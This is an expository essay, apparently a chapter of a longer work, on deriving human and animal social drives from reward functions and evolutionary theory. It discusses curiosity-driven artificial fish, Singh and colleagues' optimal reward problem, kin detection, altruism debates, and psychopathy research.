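McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, built virtual copies of the tanks and raised artificial fish in them. Each fish had a camera for an eye and a neural network that began with random connections. It learned by reinforcement learning and was rewarded only for curiosity, which roughly means that it received more reward for seeing things it could not yet predict. No part of the program rewarded it for being near other fish.

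The artificial fish still formed groups. They moved at random at first, then gradually swam closer together, and by the end their p was at least as high as that of adult zebrafish. This happened with all four versions of the curiosity reward. McGraw and colleagues suggest that other fish were the least predictable things in a bare tank, so a curious fish learned to keep them in view.

They also raised artificial orange and blue fish in separate groups, then let each fish choose between the two colours. Most spent nearly all their time with the colour they had grown up with. Real zebrafish have a weaker preference, spending about 62% of their time with the familiar type. When the researchers cut the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its strength, the artificial fish mostly lost their preference. Artificial fish raised alone showed little or no preference.

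The fish were driven by curiosity but preferred the familiar colour, probably because McGraw and colleagues switched off learning before the test. The fish went on doing what had been rewarding when they were young. If they had kept learning, the unfamiliar colour might well have become more attractive. Byrnes's algorithm for imprinting also relies on learning stopping at the right time, although it starts from an explicitly social drive.

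A general reward can produce social behaviour, as in John Watson's account of infants and their mobile. This working model illustrates the underdetermination problem from inverse reinforcement learning. In a bare tank, a reward for being near other fish and a reward for unpredictable sights lead to much the same behaviour, but only the first is a social drive.

McGraw and colleagues state that they have shown curiosity to be sufficient for grouping, not necessary. They speculate that special mechanisms for social behaviour would not have needed to evolve, but such mechanisms may have evolved anyway. When there are no fish on the other side, real fish are as likely to turn towards one fish as towards three. The artificial fish were more likely to turn towards three, so they followed a somewhat different rule. They also didn't need to eat or avoid predators, which may be why they grouped so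 strongly.

The two explanations make different predictions about a fish that has never had company. Curiosity should not make it seek out other fish until it has learned that they are interesting, whereas an innate social drive could make it do so at the first meeting. Larsch and Baier (2018), in *Biological Motion as an Innate Perceptual Mechanism Driving Social Affiliation*, found that young zebrafish will stay close to plain black dots on a screen if the dots move in the short bursts typical of a swimming zebrafish. Dots that moved smoothly attracted them much less. As their title indicates, Larsch and Baier consider this response innate. A preference for one particular rhythm is hard to explain by curiosity alone, and a fixed circuit could detect such a crude trigger. A further test would be to raise zebrafish with objects that are less predictable than other fish but do not move like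 them. If curiosity is the main cause of grouping, these zebrafish should grow up preferring the objects to other fish.

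## Deriving drives from evolutionary theory

McGraw and colleagues speculate about fish by inferring what an animal has from what evolution would have required. Similar arguments are common in the study of human motives, where researchers can't run experiments like Harlow's. Anyone making such an argument has to derive a description of how a drive works from the reason for having it.

In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate from ultimate causes. He asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had flown south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were that the days had grown shorter, a mass of cold air had just arrived, and the bird's body was ready to respond. One ultimate cause was that natural selection had favoured birds that left in time, since warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter.

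In *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* (1963), Niko Tinbergen divided the subject further by asking four questions about any behaviour, namely what triggers and controls it, how it develops in the individual, how it helps the animal survive, and how it evolved. A functional specification deals with the first two questions, and evolutionary theory mostly with the last two.

The same ultimate cause is usually compatible with several mechanisms. Our ancestors got energy from ripe fruit, which could have led to a reward for sweetness on the tongue, a reward for sugar arriving in the gut, or both. People enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy, such as those in diet cola, so sweetness must be rewarding in itself. We know this from observing behaviour, and could not have deduced it from the value of fruit.

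### The optimal reward problem

How rewarding an animal finds something can differ from how much it helps the animal reproduce, so we can't derive rewards from fitness by assuming the two are the same. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) treated evolution as a search for a good reward function and showed why they can differ.

Take a learner A, with whatever memory, senses and learning rule it has. Let R_A be the set of reward functions it could have, and P the range of environments in which it might be born, with their probabilities. If it has reward function r and is born in environment E, it learns and acts until it dies. Call the resulting life h, and let F(h) be its fitness, for example the number of its offspring. The optimal reward function is

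r* = the r in R_A that makes the average of F(h) as large as possible,

where the average is over environments drawn from P and over the lives that A might lead in each. The learner never sees F. It only tries to get as much r as it can.

Evolution selects a reward function that works across all the environments, and within that search each animal learns what works in its own. In one simulation, food and water were in different corners of the grid in different environments, so each animal had to learn the value of particular locations. The need for water was the same everywhere, so it could become part of the reward function as an innate drive.

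The clearest numbers come from a foraging simulation in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues. A simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

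Singh and colleagues considered reward functions that combined a reward for eating with a reward for doing something the bird had not recently done in its current situation. The second reward was 1 − 1/c if the bird had last taken that action in that situation c steps ago. They searched for the best weights on the two rewards and averaged the results over 200 simulated environments.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
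|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned as if its current observation contained all the relevant information, so it expected food where it had found food before and usually got stuck. The best reward function kept the bird moving systematically from corridor to corridor. With these weights, an action the bird had not taken in its situation for ten steps earned 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89, six times the reward for a worm. Someone who knew only the reward function might conclude that the bird's purpose was to explore.

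The novelty reward partly makes up for the bird's poor memory. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) compared this bird with one that remembered which corridors it had checked. In longer runs, the forgetful bird with its best reward function ate 0.075 worms per step, and the bird with the better memory ate 0.115.

They also varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan, this time letting it see the worm. Eight steps were enough to reach a worm from anywhere on the grid, so with eight or more, a reward for eating worked as well as any reward function could. With none, the bird moved at random whatever its rewards were. The extra reward helped only between these extremes, where it sometimes improved results as much as two more steps of planning did.

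Singh and colleagues cite a similar conclusion by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. An animal that fully understood how the world works would do best if it simply wanted as many descendants as possible. Real animals don't understand the world that well, so they do better if they want food and sex for their own sake.

The shaping rewards discussed earlier would not have helped the forgetful bird, because by definition they leave the best policy unchanged. If the bird wants only worms, the policy that is best according to its mistaken picture of the world is a bad one, so it needed a reward that changed its goal.

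A reward can also be for something that has no direct effect on fitness. In the simulation with food and water, only eating added to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely food-based reward also made thirst unpleasant. Fitness peaked when thirst lowered the animal's reward by an extra 0.04, and animals that cared too much about water didn't eat often enough.

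The benefit of a drive may also come much later. In another simulation, food was inside boxes but appeared only in the second half of the animal's life. The best reward function made hungry animals prefer having a box half open, so they spent their youth opening empty boxes and were ready when the food appeared. Children's play may have evolved for a similar reason, and an observer looking for its immediate benefits would not find them.

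To solve the same problem for human social drives, we would need all four ingredients. For example, if exclusion from the group was dangerous for our ancestors, a wish for approval, in the form of a separate reward for being liked, might have helped five-year-olds, who can't foresee every consequence of being rude. Someone who could foresee them all would not have needed it. The right strength and triggers for this reward depend on how five-year-olds learn, how often ancestral groups forgave people, and which signals of approval a child's brain could detect. Nobody knows these things precisely enough to put them in the equation.

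Searching for the best reward function is also difficult. Singh and colleagues tried nearly every combination on a coarse list, and *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out that this approach does not scale to larger problems. Later researchers, starting with Sorg and colleagues, developed faster methods. But evolution may not have found the best reward function either. Selection acts only on the mutations that happen to arise, so a drive can spread just by being better than the alternatives.

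### Kin detection

Evolutionary theory is more informative when the benefit is easy to calculate and the animal faces an obvious problem in getting it. Recognising relatives is such a case. According to the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper,

with both measured in offspring. Relatedness is ½ for full siblings and ¼ for half-siblings, so a full sibling is worth helping at up to half the benefit. Relatedness matters for mating too, because the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. An animal that could tell its siblings from other people's children would therefore do better at both. But it can't see relatedness, so it needs cues.

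In 1891, the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who grow up together from early childhood lose sexual interest in each other, an idea now known as the Westermarck effect. Since most children who grow up together are siblings, this would usually prevent incest. Testing the idea requires unrelated children who grow up like siblings, and researchers found such children in two societies.

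In Israeli kibbutzim, or communal settlements, children of similar ages lived together in children's houses. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up in kibbutzim and reported in 1971 that only 14 were between members of the same peer group. None of those 14 couples had been together throughout their first six years. But to interpret these figures, we would need to know how many such marriages to expect by chance, and people may avoid marrying their peers for reasons other than aversion. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed former kibbutz children for a 2009 study, few described an aversion to their peers, and many remembered being attracted to them.

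In Taiwan, some families adopted a young girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. The parents arranged the marriage regardless of what the couple wanted, so Arthur Wolf studied how these marriages turned out. He reported in *Sexual Attraction and Childhood Association* (1995) that the couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults. The effect was strongest when the girl had arrived before she was about three. Families often treated adopted girls badly, which might also have made the marriages unhappy, but general unhappiness doesn't so easily explain why the age of adoption mattered.

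Both datasets use marriage records as a stand-in for desire, and neither involves actual siblings. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) therefore surveyed more than 600 people about their own brothers and sisters. They asked each participant how often they helped a particular sibling, how willing they were to help, how disgusting they found the idea of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they considered incest between other people's siblings.

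They predicted that people use two cues to recognise siblings. The more reliable is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, which almost guarantees that the baby is your sibling. Younger siblings can't use this cue to recognise older ones, who were born first, so they would have to rely on how long the two of them had lived together while growing up.

Among people who had not seen their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn, longer co-residence went with more help, more disgust and stronger moral objections to incest. The correlations were similar in size, and the one with helping would be very unlikely to occur by chance (n = 185, p = 6 × 10⁻⁷). Among those who had seen this care, co-residence predicted none of the three.

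Older siblings could have both cues, so Lieberman and colleagues could separate the two statistically. In 128 pairs of siblings, the mother cue correlated with helping at 0.32, and still at 0.22 after controlling for co-residence. Co-residence correlated with helping at 0.24, but at only 0.04 after controlling for the mother cue. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in helping. About 84% of older siblings had the mother cue, so the comparison depends on the small minority who didn't.

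Living with a brother or sister of the same sex had no relation to views on incest (r = −0.01), although this was in a sample of only 30. This helps to rule out the explanation that people who live with their siblings for longer come from stable, traditional families, which also teach them to help each other and disapprove of incest. Co-residence also predicted feelings about siblings whom people believed to be adopted or step-siblings. The feelings seem to follow the cue even when people believe the sibling is not a genetic relative, as we would expect of a drive with a simple trigger.

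Lieberman and colleagues propose that the brain computes a "kinship index" for each familiar person. In the format used for the other drives, it looks like this:

```
WHEN     dealing with a familiar person
IF       own mother cared for this person as a newborn:
             kinship index is high
         otherwise:
             kinship index rises with years lived together
THEN     be more willing to help this person
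         be more disgusted by the idea of sex with them
STRENGTH (how much per year, or per unit of index: unknown)
FROM     (builds up until late adolescence)
```

They argue for a single index because the effects of the cues are not additive. If each cue separately influenced helping and disgust, years of living together should still have made some difference to people who had the mother cue. That is reasonable evidence for an intermediate step, but a ceiling effect might produce a similar pattern. If seeing your mother nurse a baby makes you about as devoted to the baby as you can be, living with it for longer won't add much.

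The index doesn't specify the reward function. "Be more willing to help" could mean that the sibling's happiness is more rewarding, that their distress is more unpleasant, or that helping takes less effort. These are different reward functions, but a questionnaire can't distinguish them. The diagram of the model also shows other possible cues, such as facial resemblance and smell, with question marks.

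The mother cue is a complicated trigger. A predictor trained to recognise the mother, like the one in Byrnes's algorithm for imprinting, could provide half of it, and a crude detector for a newborn's cry or smell could provide the rest. The brain would then have to notice that the two kept occurring together, link this association to one particular baby, and maintain the link as the baby grew into an adult who looked and sounded very different. Lieberman and colleagues specify what the system must compute but not how it could do so.

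They do have a good argument that the cues must be innate, whatever else people learn about families. A child can't learn from experience which signs go with being a sibling, because it would first have to know who its siblings were. Children learn other categories with the help of feedback, such as getting ill after eating the wrong berry, but nothing happens to a child who mistakes a cousin for a brother.

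### Is concern for a child a means or an end?

Evolution would favour helping relatives, but different motives could produce that behaviour. A father might comfort his daughter because he wants her to be happy, or because he wants to stop feeling bad. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that evolution would probably have produced the first motive.

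They compared psychological altruism, in which a parent wants the child to do well as an end in itself, with hedonism, in which a parent ultimately wants only pleasure and the absence of pain. They also considered a combination of the two. Parental care is a good test because it clearly increases fitness, so there is no need to explain first how selection could favour it. They expected selection to prefer a mechanism that was available, efficient and reliable, and thought the candidates clearly differed only in reliability.

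Stich's *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006) reconstructs the two mechanisms in more detail. An altruistic parent believes that the child needs help, works out the best way to help, and does it. A hedonistic parent must also believe something like "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad".

Sober and Wilson argue that a hedonistic parent's feelings might not track the child's needs perfectly, and would have to be strong enough to outweigh the pleasures of ice cream or a massage. Stich replies that fear has the same problems, yet we evolved to fear a tiger much more than a stubbed toe. Sober and Wilson also argue that a parent with both hedonistic and altruistic motives would be more reliable, like a spacecraft with a backup system. Stich replies that backups have disadvantages and that evolution often doesn't produce them, even for an organ as vital as the heart.

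He takes another of their arguments more seriously. Experience can undermine the hedonistic parent's belief that helping will bring relief. Suppose a hedonistic mother gets up every night for a baby who goes on screaming, and feels no better for it. If she learns from experience, she should eventually stop believing this, and then she would have no reason to get up. An altruistic mother would keep trying, because her wish to help never depended on that belief.

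Stich replies that the link between helping and relief might not be an ordinary belief. The mind seems to contain what he calls sub-doxastic states, which are like beliefs but which evidence hardly changes. A person can hold wrong views about English grammar and still speak perfectly, because the rules that govern their speech don't change with their opinions. If "I will feel bad unless I help" were stored this way, no number of bad nights would remove it, and the hedonistic parent would be just as reliable as the altruistic one. Stich concludes only that we can't tell from the evolutionary argument whether parents are hedonists.

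His reply is convincing within its scope, but both mechanisms assume that desires come from reasoning about how to satisfy other desires. Desires could also come from reinforcement learning. If a parent's brain produces reward whenever the child seems to be doing well, the parent will come to value the child's welfare without believing that helping is a way to feel good. Stich defines an ultimate desire as one that practical reasoning did not produce. By that definition, the parent's desire for the child's welfare is ultimate, which makes the parent an altruist even though reward created the desire.

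Sober and Wilson's worry still applies, because learned values can fade when the reward stops coming. But evolution would only have to prevent learning from changing the reward itself, as it does with the pain of a burn, rather than protect a belief. Evolutionary theory gives some reason to expect a stable source of reward connected to children's welfare. Psychologists have used laboratory experiments on altruistic motives to investigate whether an adult's concern for someone is an end in itself.

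### What genes can specify

The optimal reward problem is defined over a set R_A of reward functions the learner could have. Singh and colleagues chose this set themselves. For human drives, the set depends on which reward functions genes can build, and evolutionary psychologists and their critics disagree most about this.

Cosmides and Tooby (2013) describe the mind as full of "content-rich adaptive problem-solving systems", each for a particular kind of problem. They compare these to expert systems, computer programs that contain a specialist's rules. Each mental system has its own concepts and rules of inference, and relevant cues activate it. On this view, known as evolved modularity, R_A is very large. If it would have helped our ancestors to want high status or detect cheats, evolution could have produced a system for it. Laland (2002), in *Sense and Nonsense*, names Henry Plotkin as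 an evolutionary psychologist who rejects this school of thought.

Byrnes thinks R_A is much smaller. He regards status as too abstract to be the object of an innate desire, because of the symbol grounding problem. He accepts that people want status, but thinks this desire, like the wish to take credit, avoid blame and follow norms, grows out of a simpler innate reward.

The AI researcher Alex Turner made a similar argument in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Researchers find it hard to locate the concept of a tree even in a trained neural network they can inspect. Hardwiring a link to a learned concept is harder, because the genome specifies the wiring before the brain has learned anything. The genome therefore probably can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and makes us afraid of them. If so, our fear of death must come from simpler innate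 reactions, such as pain and fear of heights, together with what we learn. Turner draws the same conclusion for many other values and biases.

Byrnes uses this reasoning against the popular claim that evolution made people unaware of the real purposes of their own behaviour, such as laughter, because ignorance helps them deceive others. He compares this to asking a programmer to change the training code of an image classifier so that it ends up confused about the tyres of one particular model of car. No line of the code is about tyres, so there is nothing suitable to change. He thinks it is simpler, and enough, to say that people start out not knowing the purpose of laughter and that it is hard to work out.

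The argument is strong if the cortex learns from scratch, but this is disputed. Someone who believes in innate modules can reply that the genome builds the concept of status, so it doesn't have to locate a learned one. A weaker reply is that even learned concepts sometimes end up in predictable places. Skilled readers, for example, process written words in much the same patch of cortex, though reading is far too recent for genes to have put it there. An innate circuit could in principle use such regularities for older categories. This would help with faces or words in general, but much less with a thought about what one particular person thinks of you.

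The evidence on kin detection fits both views. People do seem to treat siblings specially, and Lieberman and colleagues propose that they rely on cues that stood in for siblinghood, rather than on an abstract concept of "sibling" in the genes. As both views would predict, kibbutz peers and adopted siblings also trigger the response, although everyone knows they are not related. The views differ about what lies behind the cues. An evolved module would calculate an estimate of kinship, whereas on Byrnes's view there might be only a few crude signals that adjust how rewarding or repellent a familiar person is. Surveys can't distinguish between these mechanisms.

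The practical test of a proposed drive is whether anyone can name a set of cues that would have produced it. Lieberman and colleagues can name such cues for siblings. For status, the cues might be other people's gaze, posture or tone of voice, but nobody has shown that such cues would produce the desire for status that people have.

### The matching problem

Even if genes could build a particular mechanism, we would still have to show that they did. Subrena Smith (2019) argues in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* that evolutionary psychologists can't. To explain a present-day mechanism as an adaptation, they must show that our ancestors had a mechanism of the same kind, that ours descends from it, and that it still has the same function. Smith calls this the matching problem. Because minds don't fossilise, she concludes that evolutionary psychology in its current form is impossible.

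It can be hard to tell an adaptation from a learned skill. Reading, for example, is complex and useful, and if everyone alive could read, we might easily mistake it for an adaptation. We know it isn't one because some people can't read and because we have records of when writing began, but we have no such records for jealousy or pride.

The main reply is that Smith herself accepts one such explanation. She considers it highly plausible that blinking evolved to protect the eye, partly because mammals and birds all blink. ProSocial World's *Is evolutionary psychology impossible* argues that the same kind of comparison works for attachment, maternal care and disease avoidance. If many related species share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, and so did the ancestors in between. For traits that only humans have, the article relies on inference to the best explanation, in which a hypothesis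 can be preferred because its surprising predictions turn out to be right, even if some evidence is missing.

Why Evolution Is True's *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020) also calls Smith's standard too strict, and suggests tests such as whether less promiscuous men have fewer children. That test is weaker than it looks, because the number of children men have today reflects current rather than past selection. Comparisons with other species are better evidence. Schmitt and Pilcher (2004), in *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation*, recommend combining several kinds of evidence from different disciplines, and use incest avoidance as one example.

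The replies refute the claim that such explanations are impossible, but they help explain some drives much more than others. Infant monkeys cling to soft things, and many animals treat relatives differently from non-relatives, so comparisons between species can support an old origin for contact comfort and some form of kin detection. Such comparisons are less useful for pride or the wish to be admired by strangers, which may have no clear counterpart in other species. We also know the least about the cues for these drives.

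A functional specification doesn't need to solve the matching problem, because it describes what a drive does now. If people are born with a reward for being smiled at, it belongs in the specification whether it is an adaptation, a by-product of something else or a relic that is no longer useful. Smith's argument matters when someone uses a story about the past to fill in a part of the specification that nobody has observed, such as claiming that people must have an innate cheat detector because our ancestors would have needed one. Lieberman and colleagues' claim about co-residence is much less vulnerable. They used evolutionary theory to decide where to look, but then measured whether the cue made a difference, so their result would stand even if the story about our ancestors were wrong.

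## Evidence from psychiatric and genetic conditions

Lieberman and colleagues compared siblings who had a kinship cue with siblings who lacked it. Comparing people who have a drive with people who lack it would be even more informative, but researchers can't remove a drive from a child. Some psychiatric and genetic conditions may come close to providing this comparison. Some people seem unmoved by others' suffering, some seem to have little interest in company, and some greet every stranger as a friend. If one of these social motives can change while the rest stay normal, they may come from separate drives.

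### What a dissociation can show

When a group does badly on one task and normally on another, psychologists call the pattern a dissociation. A dissociation alone is weak evidence for two separate drives, because a single drive could produce the same pattern. Suppose two social abilities depend on one drive with a normal strength of 1. The first ability needs a strength of at least 0.5, and the second at least 0.8. A condition that weakens the drive to 0.6 will remove the second ability and leave the first intact.

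If both abilities depended on a single drive, and the second needed that drive to be stronger, nobody could lose the first ability and keep the second. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one group has lost only the first ability and another has lost only the second.

Inferring separate innate drives requires several more assumptions. People with the same diagnosis must share the same underlying change. The tasks must measure motives rather than intelligence, language or the wish to impress an experimenter. The change must be in the drive itself, not in the senses that provide its input or the learning that follows from it. The rest of the brain must have developed much as it would have without the condition.

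The last assumption is doubtful for conditions that begin before birth. In *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders* (1998), the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that a small early difference can have wide effects as a child grows. A baby who looks at faces slightly less will learn less about them, and by the age of ten might have trouble with language, friendship and reading expressions. An observer could wrongly conclude that the child lacks three separate drives, when all three problems came from one weak drive.

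Compensation leads to the opposite mistake, which is to conclude from normal test scores that nothing has changed. A child who feels nothing when others are hurt could still learn what upsets people and pass a test of moral understanding. Karmiloff-Smith's own example was Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which people can get normal scores on some face recognition tests while apparently relying more than usual on individual features.

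In *Putting cognition into sociopathy* (1995), James Blair and John Morton recommended that models of antisocial behaviour keep genes, physiology, thinking and behaviour separate, because different developmental histories can lead to the same behaviour.

### The violence inhibition mechanism

Blair had already applied this approach to psychopathy, a pattern of traits that includes callousness, lack of guilt, manipulation and impulsiveness. Lorenz and other ethologists had described animals that break off an attack when their opponent shows submission. In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995), Blair proposed that people have a similar "violence inhibition mechanism" that responds to signs of distress.

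Blair, Marsh and colleagues, in *Neuro-cognitive systems involved in morality*, describe how it was supposed to work. A sad or frightened expression raises the observer's arousal, draws attention and activates a threat response in the brainstem, which usually makes the observer freeze. The expression is enough to trigger this, whether or not anyone is being violent. In the format used for the other drives, it looks like this:

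```
WHEN     another person looks or sounds sad or afraid
IF       (no condition)
THEN     freeze
         raise arousal; attend to the distress
         train thoughts of the act that caused the distress
             to trigger this reaction
STRENGTH (weak or absent in psychopathy)
FROM     (some time before the age of three)
```

The training would turn this reflex into a source of moral feeling. When a child hits another child and the victim cries, the crying triggers the reaction in the child who hit, who comes to associate it with the idea of hitting. Eventually the idea is unpleasant by itself. Byrnes's account of spiders works in much the same way, since a crude detector trains a predictor that responds to learned concepts. Blair's proposal fits well with the symbol grounding problem because a fixed circuit could plausibly detect a cry or a frightened face, and no gene would have to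 refer to hitting.

Blair based a prediction on how children think about rules. From about 39 months, children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They accept talking in class if the teacher allows it, but they think hitting is wrong even with the teacher's permission. The distinction seems to depend on whether there is a victim. In an experiment by Judith Smetana, people heard about someone who had "done dool", a nonsense phrase. They treated dool as a moral offence if it had made another person cry, but as a breach of convention if it had only led to a telling-off from the teacher.

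On Blair's theory, hitting still seems wrong when a teacher permits it because the victim still cries. Someone without the mechanism that responds to this distress would judge by the rules alone, so a psychopath should see no difference between hitting and talking in class.

### Testing the prediction

Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other men in secure hospitals to rate moral and conventional offences. According to *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*, by Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues, the other men rated moral offences as less permissible, more serious and less dependent on authority than conventional ones. The psychopaths did not distinguish between the two kinds of offence on any of these ratings.

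The theory implied that the psychopaths would be too lenient about harm, but they rated the moral offences normally. The difference came from the conventional offences, such as a boy wearing a skirt, which they judged unusually harshly. Blair suggested that they wanted to appear reformed and condemned every offence because they couldn't tell the two kinds of rule apart. That is possible, but a man who could tell them apart might also have condemned every offence to impress his doctors.

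Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They had 109 prisoners sort offences into the two kinds, so that no one could look better by condemning everything. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the offences, but IQ and some of the narrower traits that make up the total did. In *Psychopaths and blame*, the philosopher Neil Levy calls the account based on Blair's results "popular, but highly controversial".

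Research with other moral tests also suggests that any difference is small. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. These correlations account for about 3% and 1% of the variation.

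These results count against Blair's claim that people need the mechanism to tell moral rules from conventional ones, but they are weaker evidence against the mechanism itself. A child can learn from parents and teachers that hitting is wrong even if someone says it's allowed, just as someone who can't taste sugar can learn which foods are sweet. Marshall and colleagues cite a study by Maaike Cima and others, who found normal moral judgements in psychopathic offenders and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. If so, a test of moral knowledge would not detect the missing drive.

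*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) tried to test the proposed trigger more directly. The researchers noted that the usual dilemmas are about physical harm and abstract principles, whereas Blair's theory is about distress. When they separated distress from physical harm, psychopathic traits did affect judgements about causing distress. This gives Blair's theory some support, but the participants came from the general community, and a judgement about frightening someone does not measure how unpleasant it is to see them frightened.

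### Blair's revised theory

The philosopher Shaun Nichols raised a different objection in 2002. Earthquakes cause great distress, so the mechanism should make us dislike them, but we don't think an earthquake does anything morally wrong. Blair and colleagues replied that judgements of wrongness combine the emotional reaction with an understanding of what someone intended. On their account, an act that causes distress is bad, and it is also wrong if the person meant to cause harm.

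Blair also replaced the special mechanism with a more general one. In *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, Blair (2007) proposes that the amygdala, a structure deep in each side of the brain, learns to associate actions with good or bad results. A victim's fear or sadness is one bad result among many, alongside pain. The amygdala sends signals about these expected results to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that represents likely outcomes and helps guide choices. On this theory, both regions work poorly in psychopathy.

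The revision explains why psychopaths might have trouble with things unrelated to violence, such as learning that a signal predicts something unpleasant. But it makes psychopathy less useful for identifying social drives. If people with psychopathy learn poorly from punishment in general, their indifference to victims doesn't show that humans have a separate innate drive that responds to others' distress. Their innate reaction to distress could even be normal, and the problem could be in how they learn from it. Blair reports some effects that are more selective, such as weaker recognition of sad and frightened faces but usually normal recognition of disgust. These would be more informative if they are reliable.

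The best double dissociation in Blair's argument is between psychopathy and autism. Autistic children often have difficulty working out what other people think, but in a 1996 study by Blair they distinguished moral from conventional rules. Psychopaths seemed able to work out what other people think but not to distinguish the two kinds of rule. Together, these results suggested that concern about harm doesn't depend on the ability to represent other minds. But Aharoni and colleagues found no overall deficit in psychopathic prisoners' ability to make the moral distinction, so only the autism evidence is secure. It still shows that children can learn the distinction despite difficulty understanding other people's thoughts.

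Blair also argues that psychopathy has a large genetic component. He cites a study of about 3,500 pairs of twins in which genetic differences accounted for 67% of the variation in callous and unemotional traits at age seven. He thinks abuse and neglect are unlikely to be the basic cause, because they tend to make the amygdala more responsive to threats, not less. But high heritability would not show what the genes affect. They could alter an innate reaction to distress, the rate at which children learn from punishment, or their general level of fear.

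### Does psychopathy pick out one kind of person?

All these comparisons assume that psychopaths have something specific in common. Researchers usually identify them with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, in which an assessor uses an interview and the person's records to score each of 20 items from 0 to 2. A common threshold is 30 out of 40. Someone could therefore score 0 on five items, including callousness and lack of empathy, and still qualify by scoring 2 on the other 15.

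Koenigs and colleagues found signs that the label "psychopathy" covers more than one condition. They divided 24 psychopathic prisoners into low-anxiety and high-anxiety groups, because earlier theorists had suggested that only the low-anxiety group has an innate emotional deficit. They asked whether the prisoners would do harmful things for a good end, such as pushing one man off a bridge to save five people.

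| Group | Direct physical harm | Indirect harm or rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths with low anxiety (12) | 58% | 73% |
| Psychopaths with high anxiety (12) | 49% | 79% |
| Non-psychopaths (24) | 46% | 59% |

The figures are the average share of proposed actions that each group accepted. Both psychopathic groups accepted more indirect harm than the non-psychopaths, but only the low-anxiety psychopathic group accepted significantly more direct harm. The two psychopathic groups did not differ reliably on the dilemmas about killing one person to save several (p = 0.07), though the most and least anxious thirds did (p = 0.01). The groups were small, so these results justify looking for subtypes but don't prove that they exist.

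A more basic criticism is that people with high scores may not lack empathy. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review, by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues, of 66 studies that used the checklist. Only 182 of the studies' 1,672 results on empathy or recognising emotions (11%) were statistically significant. Studies with more statistical power had a larger share of null results, which suggests some of the positive findings were false.

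Roughly twice as many of the 1,672 results were significant as the 84 or so we would expect by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Either selective analysis or a small real difference could explain the excess. We can't separate these explanations by counting significant results, and the studies reported their statistics too incompletely for the reviewers to calculate an average effect.

The brain evidence is no better. Blair's revised theory implies a less active amygdala, but the meta-analysis *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* found more amygdala activity overall and no sign of a decrease, even in preliminary analyses of tasks with emotional faces. In *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) found mostly null results in the other region that matters to the theory. Earlier reviews gave a different impression. In *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy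 Has a Spin Problem*, Larsen reports that 64% of the 791 results in studies of brain structure were null, compared with an average of only 9% of the results mentioned in 45 review articles. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* tested whether exploratory studies of irrelevant regions explained the null results, and found that 67% of results were null when those studies were excluded.

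Larsen thinks the idea of psychopathy as a brain disorder has no reliable support. Green, in *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong*, defends the concept and blames the tests for the weak evidence. In many of them, people name the emotion in a photograph or describe their own feelings. Such tests could miss someone who recognises distress easily but isn't troubled by it, or who is troubled only when there is nothing to gain from ignoring it. Green also thinks psychopathic traits vary continuously, so sharp differences between groups would be unlikely.

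Her point about recognition matters because a reward function determines how people feel about distress, not whether they can identify it. A better test would borrow from the experiments with mink and calves and measure how much effort or money people will give up to stop someone else's pain when nobody will find out. But Green's reply doesn't support the older evidence, because tests too narrow to detect a lack of empathy are also too narrow to establish one.

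This also weakens Byrnes's argument, based on high-functioning sociopaths, that intelligence doesn't need the usual social drives. He may well be right, and a few clear cases would be enough to show it, but a high score on the checklist doesn't establish that someone lacks those drives.

### Autism and social motivation

For autism, the disputed drive is the wish for company. Coralie Chevallier and colleagues argued in *The social motivation theory of autism* (2012) that autistic people find social contact less rewarding from early in life. An infant who finds people less rewarding would pay less attention to them and get less practice at understanding them. Difficulties in reading other minds would then result from reduced interest, whereas many earlier theories had treated them as the starting point.

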